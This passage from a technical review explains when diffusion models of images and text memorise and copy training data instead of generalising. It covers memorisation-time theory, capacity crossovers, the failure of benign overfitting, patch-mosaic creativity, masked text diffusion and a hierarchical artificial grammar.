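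- d large eigenvalues of order p/d, which do not depend on n
- n smaller ones, between s² + v²(√(p/n) − 1)² and s² + v²(√(p/n) + 1)²
- the remaining eigenvalues, all equal to s², which affect neither the training loss nor the test loss.

Here v² and s² are constants set by the nonlinear function and the noise level, and s² nearly vanishes at low noise.

For the large eigenvalues, the factor p/d cancels and the learning time is of order 1/Δ, whatever the size of the network or the dataset. During this time the training and test losses fall together. For the group of n eigenvalues, the lower edge gives

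τ_mem ≈ p / (dΔ [s² + v²(√(p/n) − 1)²])

If p is much larger than n, both edges approach v²p/n. The p in the numerator then cancels as well, which leaves

τ_mem ≈ n / (dΔv²)

The memorisation time therefore grows in proportion to n and does not depend on the number of hidden units. The table shows how quickly the formula approaches this limit, with times in units of 1/(Δv²) and s² set to zero.

| Hidden units per dimension, p/d | Memorisation time, n/d = 4 | Memorisation time, n/d = 8 |
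|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7.1 | 19.1 |
| 640 | 4.7 | 10.1 |
| 6,400 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| limit | 4 | 8 |

With 64 hidden units per dimension, doubling the dataset multiplies the time to memorise by 2.7, so the time grows faster than linearly when p is not far above n. As n approaches p, the lower edge falls to s² and the time becomes very long at low noise. Once n exceeds p, the network has too few hidden units to memorise, even with unlimited training.

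In simulations with d = 100, p = 6,400 and between 400 and 3,200 examples, the losses separated at times that matched the formula. Part of the derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that lacks a full mathematical justification. However, the equations for the spectrum agree with those other researchers had derived rigorously for data of variance one.

For large p, the model's two times do not depend on p, whereas in the U-Net experiments both the quality time and the memorisation time fell as 1/W. The difference probably comes from the factor 1/√p in the model's output, which cancels the extra speed that more hidden units would bring. Without this factor, every component would learn p times as fast and both times would shrink as 1/p. U-Nets of different widths trained at a single learning rate may be closer to that case. In both the U-Nets and the model with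 large p, the ratio between the two times does not depend on network size.

### Noising the same image more than once

The frozen first layer is a severe restriction, and the theory covers only Gaussian data. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to the NTK of wide networks with several layers and to a broader class of data. It also replaces the exact average over noise with m noisy versions of each example, fixed throughout training. With m = 1, this is an ordinary regression problem in which every input has its own independent noise. As m grows, the best solution approaches the empirical score.

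The analysis centres on the Gram matrix, which contains the kernel's value for every pair of noisy training inputs. When n is proportional to d but much larger, the matrix's relevant eigenvalues form two groups. The large ones are of order nm/d and correspond to the main directions in which the data vary. The small ones, the memorisation group, are of order m and correspond to differences between noisy versions of the same example. With m = 1 there are no such differences, so the memorisation group does not exist. According to Urfin and colleagues, this group therefore has no counterpart in ordinary supervised learning.

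A component with eigenvalue λ takes a time of about nm/(dλ), which is of order 1 for the large eigenvalues and of order n/d for the small ones. For example, if m = 4 and constants are left out, ten examples per dimension give eigenvalues of 40 and 4, with times of 1 and 10. Twenty examples per dimension give eigenvalues of 80 and 4, with times of 1 and 20.

The number of noisy versions, m, cancels out of both times. In this theory, a model memorises only if the same examples are noised repeatedly, but noising them more times does not make it memorise sooner. This is compatible with Bonnaire and colleagues' finding that repetition does not explain the linear law. The theory assumes that every training step uses every example, so it does not settle whether steps or passes over the data matter with small batches. The relation between eigenvalues and times also assumes plain gradient descent,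 not Adam or Muon.

With larger datasets, there is more than one quality time. If n lies between d² and d³, for example, the network learns a linear approximation of the score in a time of order 1 and a quadratic one in a time of order d. Memorisation still starts after a time of about n/d. With d = 1,000 and ten million examples, these times are roughly 1, 1,000 and 10,000. Finer structure takes longer to learn, and a larger dataset lets the network learn more of it before memorisation starts. This could explain why image quality on CIFAR-10 kept improving until copying began.

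Urfin and colleagues also calculated the bias and variance of the trained network for data that vary equally in all directions. If training stops at the best moment, both vanish as the dataset grows, with each doubling of n/d halving the variance and quartering the squared bias. If training continues to the end, the variance still falls in proportion to d/n, but the bias does not shrink. Two fully trained models of this kind could therefore pass Kadkhodaie and colleagues' agreement test although both are far from the population score.

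### Removing the slow components from a model of faces

To test the theory on images, Urfin and colleagues computed the Gram matrix of an infinitely wide convolutional network for greyscale CelebA faces, with up to 3,072 images and eight noisy versions of each. They then generated faces using only the r components with the largest eigenvalues. Discarding the rest has roughly the same effect as stopping training before the network learns them.

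The images became face-like at about the same r for every dataset size, while copying began at an r proportional to n. With 3,072 images, a small r gave blurred faces. Larger values gave sharp new faces that differed from the training images in hairstyle, accessories or apparent gender, and keeping every component reproduced the training images. For the smallest datasets, copying started before the FID reached its minimum, so no r gave images that were both good and new.

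The results for faces differ from the theory only in that the group of large eigenvalues had about n members instead of the predicted d. Urfin and colleagues suspect that this is because natural images, unlike the theory's idealised data, vary much more in some directions than in others.

They also trained an ordinary U-Net on 256 faces and recalculated its Gram matrix during training. The network was not in the lazy regime, so its kernel changed, but the two groups remained separate while the share of copies rose from zero to 86%. In a second run, they added a weight penalty sized to hold back only the components below the n-th eigenvalue. This network produced no copies over 10,000 steps, whereas about half of all samples were copies without the penalty, and its test loss was no worse.

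This is the most direct evidence that the small eigenvalues cause copying in a real network, though it comes from one small dataset. The result is more encouraging than that of Gu and colleagues, who found that enough weight decay to stop copying also damaged the images. But the two results are not directly comparable, because an unchanged test loss doesn't guarantee equally good images.

### Overfitting can begin long before copying

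The random-feature model and the NTK theory measure memorisation through the losses or the learned function, but do not predict what the trained model would generate. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, solved both training and generation in the lazy regime. They assume that n and d grow in proportion, that the kernel depends on the inner product of two inputs, and that a separate model handles each noise level. The data may form several clusters but must not have heavy tails. The kernel can represent the empirical score exactly, so the network's design does not rule out memorisation.

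Their network learns a linear function that applies everywhere, plus a local correction, or bump, around each training example. The linear part takes a time of order d to learn and the bumps take a time of order n, so the ratio is n/d, as in the other models. After that, training departs from the simple picture.

| Training time | Training loss | Denoiser on new inputs | Generated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
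| order d | falling | linear, fitted to the data's covariance | Gaussian |
| higher powers of d | close to zero | treats the whole input as noise | Gaussian, at least at first |
| longer than any power of d | zero | empirical score | copies |

The test error is lowest in the first phase. Further training then makes the linear part worse, because the bumps can correct its errors on the training examples and nowhere else. Suppose that noising halves the variance of the clean data and adds noise of variance 0.5. In a direction where the clean data have variance 3, the noisy input has variance 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the best linear denoiser attributes 25% of the input to noise. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues give a formula for a closely related method, in which a penalty takes the place of early stopping. If the bump strength in that formula is 0.5, the denoiser attributes these shares to noise:

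| Training time | Share of the input treated as noise |
|---|---|
| d | 20% |
| 2d | 29% |
| 4d | 40% |
| 20d | 73% |
| 200d | 96% |

The share passes the correct value early and then approaches 100%, by which point the network no longer captures how the data vary. This happens with any training set, which would also explain the lasting bias in Urfin and colleagues' calculation. In ordinary regression, early stopping keeps a model from fitting random errors in the labels. Here the harm comes from fitting the target itself, which has practically no such randomness because in high dimensions a noisy input almost always identifies the example it came from.

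The overfitted network doesn't copy training examples because two independent random vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. A sample that starts from pure noise therefore stays away from every training example throughout generation and never enters a bump. The network behaves as if it were linear, and its samples follow a Gaussian distribution. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove this for training times up to about d^(7/6), which includes the start of overfitting but not the whole second phase. The network copies only once it reaches the empirical score, which takes a training time longer than any power of d.

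In the U-Nets trained on faces, by contrast, the delay between overfitting and copying grew only in proportion to n. The lazy theory explains why a network can overfit without copying, but it greatly overestimates how long real networks take to go from overfitting to copying. It also can't account for their realistic images, since a Gaussian distribution reproduces only the mean and covariance of the data. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues name three things that could remove this limit: hidden features that change during training, architectures with convolution or attention, and data with few underlying dimensions. All three probably apply to a U-Net trained on faces.

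The analysis also casts doubt on the test loss as a guide to when to stop training. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues compared several schedules for stopping training at each noise level and measured how far the generated distribution was from the true one. When generation ended slightly before the noise reached zero, a schedule with a higher test loss came slightly closer to the true distribution than the schedule that minimised the test loss at every noise level.

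## How many parameters memorisation takes, and what extra parameters do

The theories of memorisation time mostly assume networks with many more hidden units than training examples, which can always memorise their training set given enough time. A smaller network may be unable to, however long it trains. To find how large a network must be to memorise, Buchanan and colleagues built a model that lets one count exactly how much a memorising denoiser has to store.

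### A denoiser with M centres

Their data come from K equally likely Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, each with standard deviation v. Their denoiser is the exact formula for a mixture of M Gaussians, and training adjusts its centres μ₁, …, μ_M and a common variance s²:

D(x, σ) = (s²x + σ² Σᵢ wᵢμᵢ) / (s² + σ²), with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − μᵢ‖² / 2(s² + σ²))

With M = K, the centres can match the true cluster centres, which gives the best denoiser for the population. With M = n, they can match the training examples while s shrinks to zero, and the formula then minimises the training loss. Between these sizes, the denoiser has more centres than it needs to represent the true clusters but too few to store the whole training set.

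Solving the training problem directly is hard because the loss has many points where training could get stuck. The researchers instead compare the training losses of two reference denoisers, the true denoiser and one that stores M of the training examples and ignores the rest. They hypothesise that a trained model memorises exactly when the one that stores examples has the lower loss, for some suitable weighting of the noise levels.

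### Where storing examples becomes cheaper

Both losses have simple approximations if d is large, the clusters are far apart and n grows no faster than a power of d. A noisy point is then almost always enough to identify its cluster, and usually the training example it came from, so the minimiser's own loss is close to zero.

The true denoiser contains no training examples. It can only pull each coordinate towards the cluster centre, which leaves an average squared error of v²σ²/(v² + σ²) per coordinate. The denoiser with M stored examples makes almost no error on those M. For each of the others, it outputs a stored example from the same cluster or a blend of several. The squared distance from a training example to another member of its cluster is about 2dv², and to the average of many members about dv². The two losses are therefore approximately

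true denoiser: dv²σ² / (v² + σ²)

M stored examples: C(1 − M/n) dv², with C between 1 and 2

They are equal at the crossover

M* = n × [1 − σ² / (C(v² + σ²))]

One of their experiments has n = 200, d = 50, K = 12 and v = 1. With C = 2 and a noise level of 0.82, the losses are:

| Centres M | Loss with M stored examples | Loss of the true denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 94 | 20 |
| 100 | 50 | 20 |
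| 160 | 20 | 20 |
| 180 | 10 | 20 |

A model with 100 centres could store half of the training set, but its errors on the other half would give it more than twice the loss of the true denoiser, which needs only 12 centres. Storing examples gives a lower loss than the true denoiser only above 160 centres, or 8,000 numbers, compared with 10,000 in the whole training set.

The crossover formula depends on the noise level but not on d or K. At a noise level of 0.39, the crossover rises to about 187 centres. Training averages over many noise levels, so the overall crossover depends on how they are weighted, but for any weighting it is a fixed fraction of n.

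### How well the crossover predicts trained models

Buchanan and colleagues trained denoisers of about 20 sizes for each of 64 combinations of n, d and K. They applied the one-third distance test to 50 samples per model and defined the transition as the smallest M at which at least half the samples were copies. Small models had training and test losses close to those of the true denoiser. As M increased, the share of copies rose from almost zero to nearly 100% over a narrow range.

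They fitted the weights on the noise levels so that the crossover matched the observed transitions. The fitted crossover was always at M = 4n/5, the fraction that a noise level of 0.82 gives in the example above. On average, it was within one or two centres of the observed transition, even for combinations left out of the fit.

This is a weaker test than the accuracy suggests, because any weighting gives a fixed fraction of n, so the fit in effect adjusts a single number. It confirms that one fraction works for all the combinations, but that fraction comes from the fit rather than the theory. The weights used in training favour low noise so strongly that the formula would put the crossover at practically n if it used them.

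Training often failed from random starts, so every model started from a memorised state, with its centres on training examples and almost no variance. The smaller models moved away from this state and generalised, which is good evidence for the half of the hypothesis about smaller models. In the larger models, the starting point may have favoured memorisation.

The researchers repeated the experiment with image-like data, created by giving random colours to small pictures of clothing. With 100 training images made from four pictures, copying again began abruptly as M grew. They compared only the shape of the curves and did not test the formula on these data.

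In this model, a denoiser can also copy training examples even when comparing its training and test losses shows little sign of overfitting. If it stores only 20 of 200 examples, every sample it generates is a copy, but its loss is high on both training and test data because it fails on most of both.

*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) extends the argument about size to neural networks. It bounds the network size needed to approximate the true score and the empirical score, and shows that the two sizes differ. It also proposes reducing memorisation by pruning, which removes part of a trained network, but does not fully test this on large models.

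### Random features trained to the end

In *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, George, Veiga and Macris (2025) calculated what happens when training reaches the minimum of the loss. They used a two-layer network with a frozen first layer, trained on Gaussian data. Bonnaire and colleagues later calculated training times in the same model.

If the loss averages over all possible noise, the network generalises, with a small test error, when the number of hidden units, p, is well below n. The test error rises steeply around p = n. When p is well above n, the training error is small but the test error is large, because the network has moved towards the empirical score.

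At p = n, the network has as many trainable weights as there are numbers in the training set. The Gaussian-mixture model's transition occurs at four fifths of that number. This agreement doesn't hold for U-Nets. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a network with about 35 million parameters almost completely memorised only about three million pixel values.

Increasing m, the number of noisy versions of each example, improves generalisation below the transition at p = n but strengthens memorisation above it. When m = 1, George and colleagues saw no memorisation, and at low noise the test error was at least a hundred times smaller than with unlimited noisy versions. In practice, m grows with every pass over the data.

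To check that a high test error goes with copying, they generated samples from the random-feature model. With m = 50, it copied heavily when p exceeded n and not at all when n exceeded p. But they started generation from lightly noised training examples instead of pure noise, so the test shows only that the model returns to an example when it starts nearby. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues proved that, in a similar setting, overfitted models starting from pure noise stay away from the training examples.

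The team also trained U-Nets of two sizes on subsets of Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and generated samples in the normal way. Copying increased as the number of training images per parameter fell. For networks large enough to memorise, copying also increased with m.

### Why overfitting is not benign

These results contradict what researchers expect of large networks. In supervised learning, test error often falls as a model grows, then rises to a peak when the model is just large enough to fit every training label. Beyond that size, the error falls again, often below its first minimum. This is the usual form of double descent, in which model size varies rather than training time, and the success of very large models is an example of benign overfitting.

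Linear regression with more input dimensions (d) than training examples (n) shows how this can happen. The training inputs span only n of the d directions, and the labels carry no information about the rest, so infinitely many linear functions fit the labels exactly. Gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, which is flat in the directions the inputs don't span. If the true function is nearly flat there too, the predictions are good.

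*Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Dupuis et al., 2026) shows that this argument fails at its first step. Noise moves the training inputs in every direction, so the denoising loss has only one linear minimiser, rather than several that gradient descent could converge to. Along an unexplored direction, the training examples don't vary, so the minimiser treats the entire input as noise.

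Suppose the clean data have variance 1 in every direction and the noise level σ is 0.1. The best denoiser removes about 1% of the input in each direction, but the fitted denoiser removes 100% in each of the d − n unexplored directions. In those directions, the squared error in the score grows roughly as 1/σ⁴, so halving the noise level multiplies it by about 16. Once the network can represent every linear function, adding parameters does not reduce this error, because the solution no longer depends on p.

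They also prove a more general result that holds for any network. The idea is that no function can be close to two targets that are far apart. If a learned score were within a distance of 1 of the empirical score and within 1 of the population score, those two scores would be within 2 of each other. At low noise they are much further apart than that unless n is enormous. For both errors to be small, the proof requires at least

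n ≥ (8σ√d)^(−d′/2)

where σ is the lowest noise level and d′ is the dimension of the surface that the data occupy. If 8σ√d is 0.1 and d′ is 20, this means ten billion examples.

The formula is less useful at realistic noise levels. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, it requires more than one example only if the noise level σ is below about 0.002. Farghly and colleagues cite two common stopping points, at noise levels of about 0.0045 and 0.045, and both are above that threshold. The case against benign overfitting in working models therefore depends more on experiments than on the formula.

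In one experiment, researchers trained U-Nets of increasing width on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for a million steps, far longer than usual. The narrowest networks generated poor images, wider ones generated new images, and the widest copied the training set. As width increased, the test error fell and then rose, without a second descent.

### Double descent in a harmful form

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, did find a second descent. They gave each training example m fixed noisy versions, as George's team had, but solved the random-feature model for any m instead of only one or infinitely many. At low noise and with m above 1, the test loss of a fully trained model changes with size as follows:

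| Hidden units p | Test loss |
|---|---|
| below n | falls |
| between n and nm | rises |
| about nm | peaks |
| far above nm | falls to a plateau above the first minimum |

The test loss peaks where the network can just fit all nm noisy examples. With m = 1, the peak is at p = n, and the loss then falls below its first minimum in larger networks, as in ordinary regression. With m = 2 or more, it no longer falls below that minimum. As m grows, the peak moves to larger networks, but the loss still starts to rise at p = n.

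This explains why some researchers saw a peak and others did not. George's team found one with m = 1 but none with unlimited noise samples. Farghly's U-Nets received fresh noise at every step for a million steps, so any peak would lie far beyond the model sizes tested.

To test the theory on images, Urfin and colleagues trained U-Nets with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on small greyscale CelebA faces. They found the same rise, peak and high plateau. The peak was roughly where the number of parameters equalled nmd, which is about 17 million for 2,048 faces with eight noisy versions each. They don't expect this rule to hold in general, because a convolutional network reuses its parameters across the image.

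As a rough guide, the rule puts the peak at far more parameters than ordinary models have. A typical training run on CIFAR-10 adds noise to each image about 2,000 times. With 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, the rise would begin at about 150 million parameters and the peak would be at around 300 billion. EDM, which copied no training images when trained on the full dataset, has 56 million parameters.

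The plateau is high because training still selects a well-behaved solution, but one that approximates the empirical score instead of the true score. Urfin and colleagues computed a third loss, on the training images with fresh noise, that measures the distance to the empirical score. This loss was very small in the largest networks. The mechanism that makes overfitting benign in regression therefore operates here too, but it brings the network closer to the empirical score, and so closer to copying the training images.

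The bias and variance of the trained network also follow this pattern. In regression, both fall beyond the peak, whereas in the diffusion models the variance falls but the bias levels off at a high value. In the random-feature model, the bias starts growing at about p = n, well before the peak. A small network has a high bias because it cannot represent the population score, while a large one could represent it but learns a different function when the training loss is minimised.

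### What early stopping restores

Extra parameters are harmful only if training continues too long. When Urfin and colleagues stopped training each U-Net at its lowest test loss, the peak vanished and the test loss fell steadily as the networks grew. A large network stopped early had a lower test loss than any small network trained to the end. In the random-feature model, a well-chosen penalty on the weights had the same effect.

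Farghly's team likewise found that with early stopping, the test error of their U-Nets no longer grew with width. In their linear model, if the training time is at most of order 1/σ², the test error stays bounded as the noise level σ falls. These results fit Marion and Wu's finding that larger networks produce better images before memorisation begins.

However, image quality did not improve as smoothly as the test loss, and the FID of Urfin's early-stopped U-Nets still showed a double descent. The researchers suspect that the test loss measures image quality imperfectly and that stopping at the best FID instead would remove the double descent, but they have not shown this. They also tested only one image dataset, and their networks were much smaller than the best current ones.

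Noising each image more times also improves image quality when training is stopped early. With 16,384 faces, the FID of early-stopped U-Nets improved quickly as the number of noisings per image, m, increased, and then levelled off. Avoiding repeated noising would therefore reduce memorisation but also lower image quality.

Using one network for all noise levels also gives some protection against memorisation. Most of the solvable models fit a separate function at each noise level, whereas the function a real network learns has to change gradually from one level to the next. Farghly and colleagues tested an extreme case, a U-Net that received no information about the noise level. They trained it on increasingly wide ranges of noise and measured its error at the lowest level in each range. As the range widened, the training error rose, while the test error first fell and then rose. Some sharing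 across noise levels therefore reduces overfitting, but too much makes the network inaccurate.

### Why parameter count is not capacity

The solvable models treat all inputs alike, so their capacity depends only on how many weights they have. The structure of convolutional networks can prevent memorisation however many weights they have. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) identifies two constraints. The first is locality, which means that each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. The second is translation symmetry, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the network applies the same filters everywhere.

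They derived the denoiser that minimises the training loss under both constraints. Its output at a pixel is

Σ_q w_q × (centre pixel of q), with w_q proportional to exp(−‖x_patch − q‖² / 2σ²)

where x_patch is the noisy patch around the pixel and q runs over every patch of that size in the training images. The formula is that of the ordinary minimiser with patches in place of whole images. Each pixel is drawn towards the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings, and distant pixels can follow different training images.

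A denoiser with only translation symmetry could generate only shifted copies of training images. A denoiser with only locality could combine patches from different images, but only in their original positions. A denoiser with both can place any training patch anywhere. Kamb and Ganguli call the resulting images patch mosaics.

Suppose the training set is one black image and one white image, and patches are 3 by 3 pixels. An unconstrained minimiser generates only these two images. Under the two constraints, an image is a possible end point if every pixel has the majority colour of its patch. Any pattern of vertical stripes at least two pixels wide qualifies (if the image wraps around at its edges), so the number of possible end points grows exponentially with image size. Adding parameters would not make this denoiser reproduce only its two training images.

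Locality also reduces the amount of data needed. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives similar formulas for models that corrupt images by replacing pixel values at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. If each pixel is either black or white, there are 2^1,024 possible 32 by 32 images but only 512 possible 3 by 3 patches. A modest training set can therefore contain most of the patches that occur in the population, even though it contains almost none of the images.

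To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks, then compared the images pixel by pixel using r², which is 1 for a perfect match. For residual networks (which keep the image at full resolution), the median r² was between 0.90 and 0.96 on four image collections. For U-Nets without attention, it was between 0.89 and 0.93 on three of them. On CelebA, the version of the formula without translation symmetry matched the U-Net better, at 0.90, probably because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every photograph.

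The formula even reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so separate parts of the image turn into legs regardless of how many there already are.

### Where the patch theory stops

Many image generators include attention layers, which let every part of an image influence every other part and so break the assumption of locality. For a U-Net with attention trained on CIFAR-10, the patch formula's predictions matched the network's outputs with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary minimiser, which only copies training images. The patch formula is the better description, but it still doesn't capture much of what the network does. The network often produced a recognisable object where the formula gave only an incoherent mosaic of similar colours and shapes.

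Even without attention, a U-Net can use information from beyond a local patch. In Kamb and Ganguli's U-Net, an output pixel can depend on the whole 32 by 32 image, while in their residual network it can depend on at most 17 by 17 input pixels. The U-Net therefore learned to rely on the small patches that describe it so well, and longer training or a smaller dataset could change this. The U-Nets in earlier experiments copied entire images when they were trained on few enough of them.

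The theory also takes the patch size at each noise level from the trained network it is meant to explain, so it cannot predict when the patches will cover the whole image and copying will begin. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) notes that earlier work left this transition unexplained for more powerful models. The paper treats denoising as guessing the source of a noisy observation. In its model, more noise or a more limited view of the input makes the guess less certain and shifts the model from memorisation to generalisation.

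Even a network that cannot memorise whole images may copy parts of them, producing a patch mosaic. At the end of generation, every pixel in the mosaic equals a pixel in some training image, and the area around it resembles the area around that training pixel.

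## Diffusion models of text and of an artificial grammar

Text consists of tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. Gaussian noise doesn't suit tokens, because there is nothing halfway between one letter and another. Most diffusion models of text hide tokens instead, and usually use a transformer in place of a U-Net. Testing them therefore shows whether memorisation time still grows with the size of the dataset without Gaussian noise, U-Nets or images.

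### Masked diffusion

For each training sequence, masked diffusion picks a random ratio r between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability r. The network then estimates the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. Its loss, in the form that Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, use, is

loss = E (1/r) Σᵢ −log p(xᵢ | visible tokens), summed over the masked positions i

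where xᵢ is the original token at position i. Generation starts from a row of masks. At each step the sampler fills in one or more positions, which then stay fixed. A next-token model, the usual kind of language model, predicts each token only from those before it.

As with images, the loss has a known minimiser. For each hidden position, it gives every token a probability equal to its frequency there among the training sequences that match the visible tokens. Suppose the training set consists of "red cars stop" and "old dogs bark". At the start, every position has two equally likely candidates. Once the sampler has put "red" in the first position, only one training sequence still matches, so the rest must be "cars stop". A sampler that fills one position per step therefore always reproduces a training sequence. A sampler that fills all three at once draws them independently, so only two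 of the eight equally likely results are training sequences, and the other six are mixtures such as "red dogs stop".

### Copying passages from Wikipedia

Favero and colleagues trained MD4, a masked diffusion model with about 165 million parameters, on text8, a collection of Wikipedia text split into single characters. Their training sets had between 64 and 1,024 sequences of 256 characters each. The largest had 262,144 characters, or about one for every 630 parameters.

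To measure copying, they generated 1,024 texts at regular points in training and calculated the Hamming distance between each text and its closest training sequence. This is the number of positions at which two sequences differ, which they divided by the length. A text with eight wrong characters out of 256 has a distance of 0.03. The measure would not detect a passage copied one position too far to the left, and unrelated texts agree in some positions by chance, so the change during training is more informative than the value.

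The training and test losses fell together at first, then the test loss rose and the generated texts became copies of the training text. The memorisation time, defined by the gap between the two losses as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, again grew in proportion to n. After 524,288 steps on 1,024 sequences, or about 33,000 epochs, the model reproduced whole passages with a few misspellings, such as "redublican patty" for "republican party".

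The linear rule therefore holds for a different kind of noise, network and data. The experiment is less informative about generalisation, because the largest training set is about as long as a short novel, which is probably far too little text to learn English from, and a falling test loss does not show which regularities the model has learned.

### A grammar with known rules

To find out what a model learns before it copies, Favero and colleagues turned to the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar that builds strings from the top of a tree downwards. Each symbol turns into s symbols on the level below, following one of m equally likely rules. There are L levels of rules and v possible symbols on each level, and no two symbols can produce the same group. The rules are chosen at random and then fixed. Here is a small grammar with s = 2, m = 2, L = 2 and v = 3:

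| Level | Rules |
|---|---|
| Upper | X → AB or CC; Y → BA or CA; Z → AC or BB |
| Lower | A → ab or ca; B → bc or aa; C → cb or ba |

Starting from X, the rules can give AB and then abbc. The string acbc breaks a lower rule, because no symbol produces ac. In abca, both halves are valid, but each comes from A, and no upper rule produces AA. Only 24 of the 81 possible four-letter strings are valid. A program can check every string a model generates, find the level at which any error occurs, and check whether the string appears in the training set.

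A network trained on such strings never sees the capital letters. It can still infer them, because ab and ca both come from A and so occur next to the same neighbours. It needs enough strings for these correlations to stand out from chance, and the correlations for deeper rules are weaker. In earlier work, Favero and colleagues found that learning the rules up to level ℓ, counted from the bottom, takes about

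v × m^(ℓ+1) strings

and a number of training steps proportional to that figure.

The main grammar has v = 16, m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3, which gives strings of eight tokens. A model needs about 256, 1,024 and 4,096 training strings to learn the three levels respectively. The grammar has 262,144 valid strings, so a model can learn all of it from about one in 64 of them. A fourth level would double the length of the strings and multiply the number of valid strings by about 65,000, but only quadruple the number needed for training. A model can therefore learn data with this kind of structure without the exponentially large training set that would be needed to make the exact minimiser harmless.

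### Valid strings before or after copying begins

The researchers trained U-Nets with about 400 million parameters on sets of 256 to 16,384 strings. In these runs, the noise replaced tokens with other random tokens instead of masks. They generated 1,024 strings at each checkpoint and counted copies and invalid strings.

With fewer than 4,096 training strings, the share of invalid strings fell only when copying began, because the models produced valid strings by reproducing the training set. With 4,096 or 16,384 strings, this share dropped below 15% before copying began, and the number of steps this took did not depend on the size of the training set. The memorisation time was again proportional to n, so the generalisation window was longer for the larger set.

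The largest training set contains a sixteenth of all valid strings, so even a perfect model would produce a training string in about 6% of its samples by chance.

A model that generates only valid strings could still be unfaithful to the grammar by using a few rules all the time and ignoring the others. The model trained on 16,384 strings and stopped after 32,768 steps used all the rules about equally often and chose them nearly independently, as the grammar does. Few image experiments can check the generated distribution this directly.

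### Local rules without deep ones

Between learning nothing and learning the whole grammar lies what Favero and colleagues call partial generalisation. They trained a model with about 700 million parameters on 1,024 strings from a deeper grammar, with L = 5 and m = 3. The formula gives the number of strings each level needs, up to a constant factor:

| Level | Strings needed | Result with 1,024 strings |
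|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 144 | learned before copying |
| 2 | 432 | learned before copying |
| 3 | 1,296 | close to the limit |
| 4 | 3,888 | errors fall only with copying |
| 5 (highest) | 11,664 | errors fall only with copying |

Before it began copying its training data, the model generated strings that were correct over short stretches but wrong as a whole. Similarly, the faces generated by the two CelebA models were coherent only in their details.

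In this situation, no stopping time produces new strings that obey the deep rules. Strings generated before the memorisation time break those rules, and later ones obey them only because they are copies of the training data. Early stopping prevents copying at any dataset size, but the model can learn the deeper rules only from more data. The levels are less distinct in natural data, so Favero and colleagues expect quality to improve more smoothly with time and data.

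The agreement test does not detect this failure because it does not measure bias. Two models trained on separate sets of 1,024 strings made almost the same predictions until they began to memorise, although neither had learned the grammar's two highest levels.

### Hundreds of passes over the same text

The text8 models made thousands of passes over a tiny dataset. Developers of large language models have mostly made a single pass over an enormous one, as *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out. Because good text is running short, that study fitted a formula for the value of further passes. Prabhudesai and colleagues applied it to masked diffusion:

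effective tokens = U + U × R × (1 − exp(−(E − 1)/R))

U is the number of unique tokens, E is the number of passes, and R measures how slowly repetition loses its value. R was about 500 for diffusion models and about 31 for next-token models. By the formula, 101 passes over the same text are equivalent to one pass over about 92 times as much fresh text for a diffusion model, and about 31 times as much for a next-token model.

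They trained 100 diffusion models and 100 next-token models, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 passes. With 100 million tokens, the best next-token model reached a test loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and further training made it worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes. This advantage depends on repeating the data. After one pass, at the model size recommended for a single pass, the diffusion model had a loss of 10.65, against 7.07 for the next-token model.

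Diffusion language models can overfit if trained for long enough, although Prabhudesai and colleagues saw no overfitting in their shorter runs. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models for up to 1,000 passes over the data and found that the test loss eventually rose if the dataset was small enough and the model large enough. More unique text delayed the rise and larger models brought it forward, as also happens with copying in image models.

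A companion study, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), fitted a formula to more than 20,000 runs. It predicts these numbers of passes before the test loss rises:

| Parameters | 100 million unique tokens | 1 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 175 | 430 | 1,057 |
| 1 billion | 105 | 260 | 641 |
| 10 billion | 29 | 73 | 181 |

The figures are rough. The researchers warn that their fit tends to overestimate the number of passes, and that they cut off a second descent of the loss in some long runs. The formula is also hard to reconcile with the results of Prabhudesai and colleagues, since it allows 500 passes over 100 million tokens only for models with fewer than about 60 million parameters.

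In the formula, the number of passes grows as U^0.39 and shrinks as p^0.55, where p is the number of parameters. If the batch size is fixed, the number of training steps then grows as U^1.39, so doubling the text multiplies the steps by 2.6, compared with 2 under the linear rule. Limited capacity may partly explain the difference. A billion-parameter model trained on a billion tokens has one parameter per token, and in the random-feature model, too, memorisation time grows faster than linearly when the network isn't much larger than its dataset. The two measurements also track different events, since one uses a minimum in the test loss and the other a fixed gap between the losses.

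For a fixed amount of text, the lowest test loss that Ni and colleagues could reach with any number of passes first fell as the model grew, then rose. For a billion tokens, the formula gives an optimum of only 222 million parameters and 569 passes. The image experiments did not show this effect, and the test loss of Urfin and colleagues' early-stopped U-Nets kept falling as the networks grew.

### Why diffusion models tolerate repetition

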